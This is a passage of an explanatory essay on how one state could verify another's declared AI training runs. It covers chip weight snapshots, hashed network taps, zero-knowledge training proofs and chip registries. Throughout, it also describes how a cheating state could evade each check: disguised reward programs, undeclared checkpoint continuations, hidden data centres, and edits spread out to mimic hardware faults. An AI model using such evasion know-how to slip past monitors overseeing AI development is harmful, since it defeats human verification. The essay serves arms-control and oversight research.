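A's most promising option may be to declare the training truthfully but disguise its purpose. During reinforcement learning, for example, A could use a scoring program that gives low scores to successful network attacks, and give the program a name that suggests ordinary safety training. The rollouts, scores and weights would all be genuine, so re-execution would reproduce them. To detect the disguise, B would have to read the scoring program and compare the model's attempts with the scores they received. Baker and colleagues say that better tests are still needed for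 data and code designed to fool partial re-execution, and list this as an unsolved research problem.

A could also avoid forgery by training a second, weaker model and submitting it with its true record. Every check on the record would pass, and B could discover the stronger model only by finding out that A had used its processors for another run.

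## How can an inspector know that no training was left out of the record?

B's inspectors could repeat every segment that A declared, find no mismatch, and still miss a stronger model from an undeclared run. For example, A could copy the genuine day-53 checkpoint, train the copy on network attacks for another week, and keep that week out of the record. This would take much less compute than a whole separate run, and every declared checkpoint would still be genuine.

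B can't tell from a training transcript alone whether it is complete, because a missing run leaves no trace in the records of the others. The most direct source of outside evidence is the hardware. If B knows what A's processors did all year, A has to match each stretch of work to a declared run. According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors have to account for the work of every data centre they know about and make sure that the owner has no large hidden ones.

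The crudest way to account for known data centres is to use power meters to estimate how much computation each one carried out, then compare that with the total for its declared work. If the estimate could be wrong by 5%, A could hide the equivalent of 18 days of training a year on its whole cluster. A could also declare secret training as answering customers' questions, so B would have to re-run samples of the declared question-answering too. Researchers have proposed three ways to collect more specific evidence: snapshots of the weights in each chip's memory, recordings of the traffic between machines, and cryptographic proofs.

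### Snapshots of the weights in memory

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that AI chips should log small traces of the training they carry out. It would work roughly like this:

1. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each chip holds a slice of the weights. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the chip and copies the slice to the owner's storage.
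2. The firmware hashes the slice. It either stores the hash on the chip, where only the firmware can write, or signs it and sends it to a server that the inspectors trust.
3. For each hash, the owner gives the inspectors the hash of a training transcript that accounts for those weights.
4. The two sides check the transcript on a small, isolated cluster that both trust, by repeating some of its segments.
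5. Inspectors examine a random sample of the owner's chips. They check the serial numbers, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.

The snapshots have to be taken at random moments, or A could load weights from a declared run just before each one. A slice contains millions or billions of numbers, so it is practically impossible for two different runs to produce the same slice by chance. If A secretly trained a copy of the day-53 checkpoint, some chips would log slices that fit none of its declared runs. A would then have to forge a transcript for them, or disable the logging and hope that B didn't inspect those chips.

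For secret training that lasts no longer than the time between inspections, Shavit's formula for the number of chips to inspect comes down to

$$n=\frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln\big(1-q\,(1-e^{-ft})\big)}$$

$q$ is the share of the owner's chips used in the hidden training, $t$ is the number of days the training lasted, and $f$ is the average number of snapshots per chip per day. $p$ is the chance of finding at least one chip with an incriminating snapshot. Shavit assumes each chip saves one snapshot every ten days on average and aims for a 90% chance. If A owned 100,000 chips and secretly used 5,000 of them for 30 days, B would need to inspect 48. If A continued from a checkpoint for a single day on 1,000 chips, B would need to inspect about 2,400.

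The method is therefore much better at finding a whole secret run than a short secret continuation. Shavit designed it for the largest runs and says it does not cover fine-tuning of existing models. The number of inspectors needed for the largest runs looks manageable. Shavit estimated that finding a run of $10^{25}$ operations among ten million chips would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year, which is work for about 232 people. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

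B would have to trust the firmware and the company that writes it. If A could put pressure on that company, the firmware might contain a hidden way to switch off the logging. A also has the chips, and with unlimited physical access it could probably defeat their protections. Shavit responds that most such attacks damage a chip in ways an inspector could see.

Parts of this already exist. Many chips accept only firmware that their maker has signed, and Nvidia used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining. The logging has been designed but not built. Hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use in 2023, many without the necessary security features. Firmware can't reliably distinguish training from other heavy computation, such as climate modelling, so Shavit would exempt some chips at first. The design also depends on catching forged transcripts, which nobody can yet do reliably.

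### Recording the traffic between machines

Cankaya would leave the chips as they are and monitor the cables. The sealed evaluation room described earlier is one half of his design, and network taps, which copy the data passing through a cable, are the other. Guards and sensors watch a group of A's machines, and every permitted link into or out of the group has a tap on it. The system then works in four steps:

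1. The taps hash all the traffic without interpreting it. Only the hashes leave the data centre.
2. A calculates the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the taps send B nothing else.
3. A stores the traffic, or whatever it needs to recreate it, with a list of what each part was, such as a file download or an answer to a prompt.
4. Later, B picks hashes at random. A brings the matching traffic into the sealed room, where each side's computer repeats the declared work and checks that it produces the same traffic.

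If A's declared work can't reproduce some of the traffic, A has to explain where that traffic came from. A secret job needs data and instructions from outside the group, and A has to send the results out of the group to use them elsewhere. The job is therefore likely to leave traffic that A would have to lie about.

Cankaya assumes the worst about the owner's abilities, that it is a government working with all its companies and has some of the best hackers in the world. But Cankaya also assumes that the owner wants to keep any cheating secret, so the taps, like random requests for files, only have to make exposure likely enough to deter the owner from cheating.

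Cankaya concedes that A could rehearse its attacks on a replica of the system. But if A disabled a tap, B would notice that the hashes had stopped. A would have to make the tap produce false hashes, and have traffic ready that matched them and looked like honest work.

The number of checks B needs depends on the share of work that A hides, and hardly at all on the size of A's data centres. If A secretly trained on its whole cluster for one day a year, it would hide 0.27% of the year's work. B would have a 95% chance of catching this by checking about 1,100 random moments from the year, assuming that a check of any moment from that day would expose the secret training.

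Training is harder to monitor this way than everyday use. When a model answers prompts, a few hundred chips can work as a closed group, and the traffic needed to identify the work is mostly text. During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates to the weights. B would have to either treat the whole cluster as one group, and see much less of what happens inside it, or tap the far faster links between chips and record only random samples.

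Memory tests could help with a large group of machines. B's device fills all the unused memory with random data, then requests pieces of it and times the replies. If A had used the space for a secret job, A would have to fetch the data from somewhere else, and the replies would be too slow. Filling the group's working memory takes tens of minutes, and filling its disks takes hours. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has shown that such timing can distinguish one server's memory from another's over a network.

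A might also smuggle data past the taps by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks keeping such leaks below a few kilobits per second is much more realistic than stopping them completely. At one kilobit per second, leaking a trillion-weight model would take about 500 years.

As in the sealed room, neither side has to trust the other's processors. But both have to trust some simple optical parts, which they can inspect, and accept permanent guards, cameras and random inspections. Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use network taps, but Cankaya knows of no commercial device that hashes traffic at full speed with circuits as simple as his design requires. Engineers are still testing whether they can split the signals on the fastest links between AI chips without disturbing them. Baker and colleagues studied monitoring both on the chip and from outside it, and concluded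 that without substantial further research, states could probably get around either one.

### Proofs that keep the training secret

A could use a zero-knowledge proof to convince B that a statement about secret data is true without showing B the data. For instance, A could prove that its declared code and data produced a certain checkpoint without revealing the code, the data or the checkpoint. Cankaya would use such proofs instead of the sealed room if they became practical.

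Most existing systems prove computations much smaller than a training run. For example, zkLLM took 803 seconds on one processor to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. Training is substantially harder to prove, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), because it runs for a long time, carries its state from one step to the next and often involves randomness.

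A "proof of training" can also show less than its name suggests. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that every update followed the declared method from proofs that a checkpoint reaches a certain score on text chosen by an auditor. The second kind takes the same amount of work however long the training lasted. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) appears to be of this kind, since its public statement covers the model's design, a commitment to its weights, the test texts and a claimed value. Such a proof could show B how well a checkpoint performs, but not which data A used or what else A trained.

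Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argue that states could verify the training itself, even for the largest models. An earlier estimate, which they cite from Baker and colleagues, put the overhead at about 500,000 times the computation used in training. They avoid most of this overhead by proving only random samples of the computation.

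Before training, A commits to its data, its starting weights and an exact description of the method. During training, A's software hashes six sets of intermediate results in every layer at every step, and taps hash the messages between servers. B later picks a step and some of the numbers calculated in it. A repeats the step and produces a proof that those numbers fit both the declared method and the earlier hashes. If B checks 4,605 random numbers from one set of results, the chance of missing an error that affects at least 1% of the numbers in that set is about $10^{-20}$.

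The system produces three types of proof. A makes the first, a genesis proof, before the main run. B picks random examples from the committed data, and A proves that it trained the starting weights on them for one step by the declared method. The second is a step proof, which A produces for any later step that B selects. The third, an ex-ante attestation, enforces limits that A accepted in advance, such as a maximum number of operations or a ban on reinforcement learning. Each step proof then includes a running total that must stay under the limit.

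These proofs can expose some kinds of omission. If A ran more steps than it declared, the taps would record too many rounds of messages. If A trained on $\alpha$ times as much data as it declared, some steps would use texts that are not in the committed dataset. The chance that $Q$ random checks find at least one such step is

$$1-\alpha^{-Q}$$

B would need seven checks for a 99% chance of detecting the added data if A had doubled its data, and 463 if A had added only 1%.

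A few false steps are harder to find. If A cheated in one step out of 100,000 and B checked 1,000 steps, B would have a 1% chance of finding the false one. For a model with 405 billion weights, a full check of one step would take about seven hours on 1,024 processors and cost about $14,000. A thousand full checks would cost $14 million, compared with about $100 million for the training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking would cost only a third of one percent of the training budget, but they assume ten full checks and many smaller ones.

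They estimate that the system would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training. Most of this comes from making the arithmetic exactly repeatable, which slowed training by 1.6 to 8.2% when they measured it on a model with 7 billion weights and eight processors. They expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips. But they also list thirteen open problems:

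| Area | What remains to be solved |
|---|---|
| Proofs | A faster way to check large multiplications despite rounding; less work for each multiplication; a proof of the backward pass, which calculates how to change the weights |
| Repeatable training | A repeatable version of the slowest calculation that adds less than 5%; proof rules for each type of processor |
| Evidence from hardware | An openly designed tap that works at full network speed; matching recorded messages to training results; observing traffic inside a server; telling hardware faults from cheating |
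| Other kinds of training | Mixture-of-experts models; reinforcement learning; runs spread over several data centres |
| Software | A converter from ordinary training code to the exact description that the proofs require |

The backward pass is the greatest risk. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, nobody has proved it for a full language model with the arithmetic processors actually use, and a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the whole system. The 36-month timeline therefore looks optimistic, and the paper's title overstates what has been demonstrated.

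The system also covers only the pretraining of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Some leading models use a mixture of experts instead, with only a small fraction of the weights active for each token. The system doesn't cover reinforcement learning either, so even a finished version would leave out the stage in which A would most likely teach its model to attack networks. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues believe they can extend the design, and would start with reinforcement learning in which a fixed program scores the answers, as in mathematics and coding.

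Even with zero-knowledge proofs, B would still need its own equipment in A's data centre, because without a tap A could commit to a consistent record of calculations that never took place. A version that relies on existing network cards would be easier to install, but B would then have to trust the cards' maker, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that any agreement meant to withstand well-funded cheats needs physical taps. But these taps miss traffic inside a server, so A could train a small enough model on one machine without the taps recording any of it.

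### Data centres that B doesn't know about

All three methods work only on chips that B can find. Shavit proposes that an international group track every AI chip from the factory to its owner and keep a directory of who has each one. This is plausible because, in 2023, fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips with features small enough for efficient training. Inspectors would check the directory by asking to see randomly chosen chips. The directory would miss chips sold before it began, and A could build a hidden data centre from them.

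Baker and colleagues would also rely on people. States could protect and reward whistleblowers, interview staff, and use their intelligence agencies, with satellite images as a supplement. These methods need little new technology, so states could begin using them long before taps or logging chips are ready. How well the methods work depends on how many people know about the cheating, how loyal those people are, and how well they lie.

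Baker and colleagues study only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, but a secret continuation from a checkpoint could be smaller. If A moved a copy of the day-53 checkpoint to a hidden site with a tenth of its processors, it could repeat the last week of training there in about ten weeks. This would require fewer chips, less power and fewer staff than a whole run, and would leave fewer clues. The option becomes more attractive to A as B monitors A's declared data centres more effectively.

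B has another chance to detect secret training when A uses the resulting model. One rule that Cankaya suggests would forbid states from running any model that is not on an approved list, even internally. Taps in A's known data centres could then expose an unlisted model, wherever A had trained it. But as Shavit points out, weights can spread without a trace, and running a model takes less specialised hardware than training one. A could still train and use a secret model without B detecting it, but only on hardware it had managed to hide.

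### When an honest record doesn't match

Processors occasionally calculate a wrong result without reporting an error. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of about one such fault per 10,000 to 100,000 processor-hours. If A trained for sixty days on 16,000 processors, about as many as Meta used for Llama 3 405B, it would use 23 million processor-hours and have between 230 and 2,300 faults. If these fell at random across A's 500 segments, between 37% and 99% of the segments would contain at least one. If B accepted only segments it could repeat exactly, it could reject most of an honest record.

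A mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate. Once the two sides have found the first step where their results differ, they can look at what changed. A fault usually affects one calculation at random or recurs in the same failing part. To harden a model, A would have to change many weights in a coordinated way over many steps. Crude hardening should be easy to distinguish from a fault, but if A were careful, it could spread its changes out to look like faults, and nobody has a reliable statistical test for telling the two apart.

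The states could agree to excuse some unexplained mismatches, but A could use this allowance to hide secret work. If they excused a mismatch in one of every 1,000 checks and A's machines hardly ever failed, A could hide nearly nine hours of work a year on its whole cluster. B should therefore ask for an explanation of every mismatch, including the ones it excuses. It could require A to keep its temperature and memory-error logs and to hand over any suspect processor for testing.

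Cankaya wants the states to agree beforehand on a series of steps, each requiring deeper disclosure than the last, that ends in a finding of either technical error or cheating. He doesn't specify the steps. He cites the mistaken assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against acting too confidently on unclear technical evidence.

A would have to reveal some of its secrets at each further step. Even if A were honest, it might refuse to go on, but Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt. B could also raise false alarms to see more of A's files. Cankaya recommends that a third party have its own computer in the sealed room alongside those of the two states. That computer could help settle whether A's result was wrong, but the states would still have to judge whether the error was deliberate.
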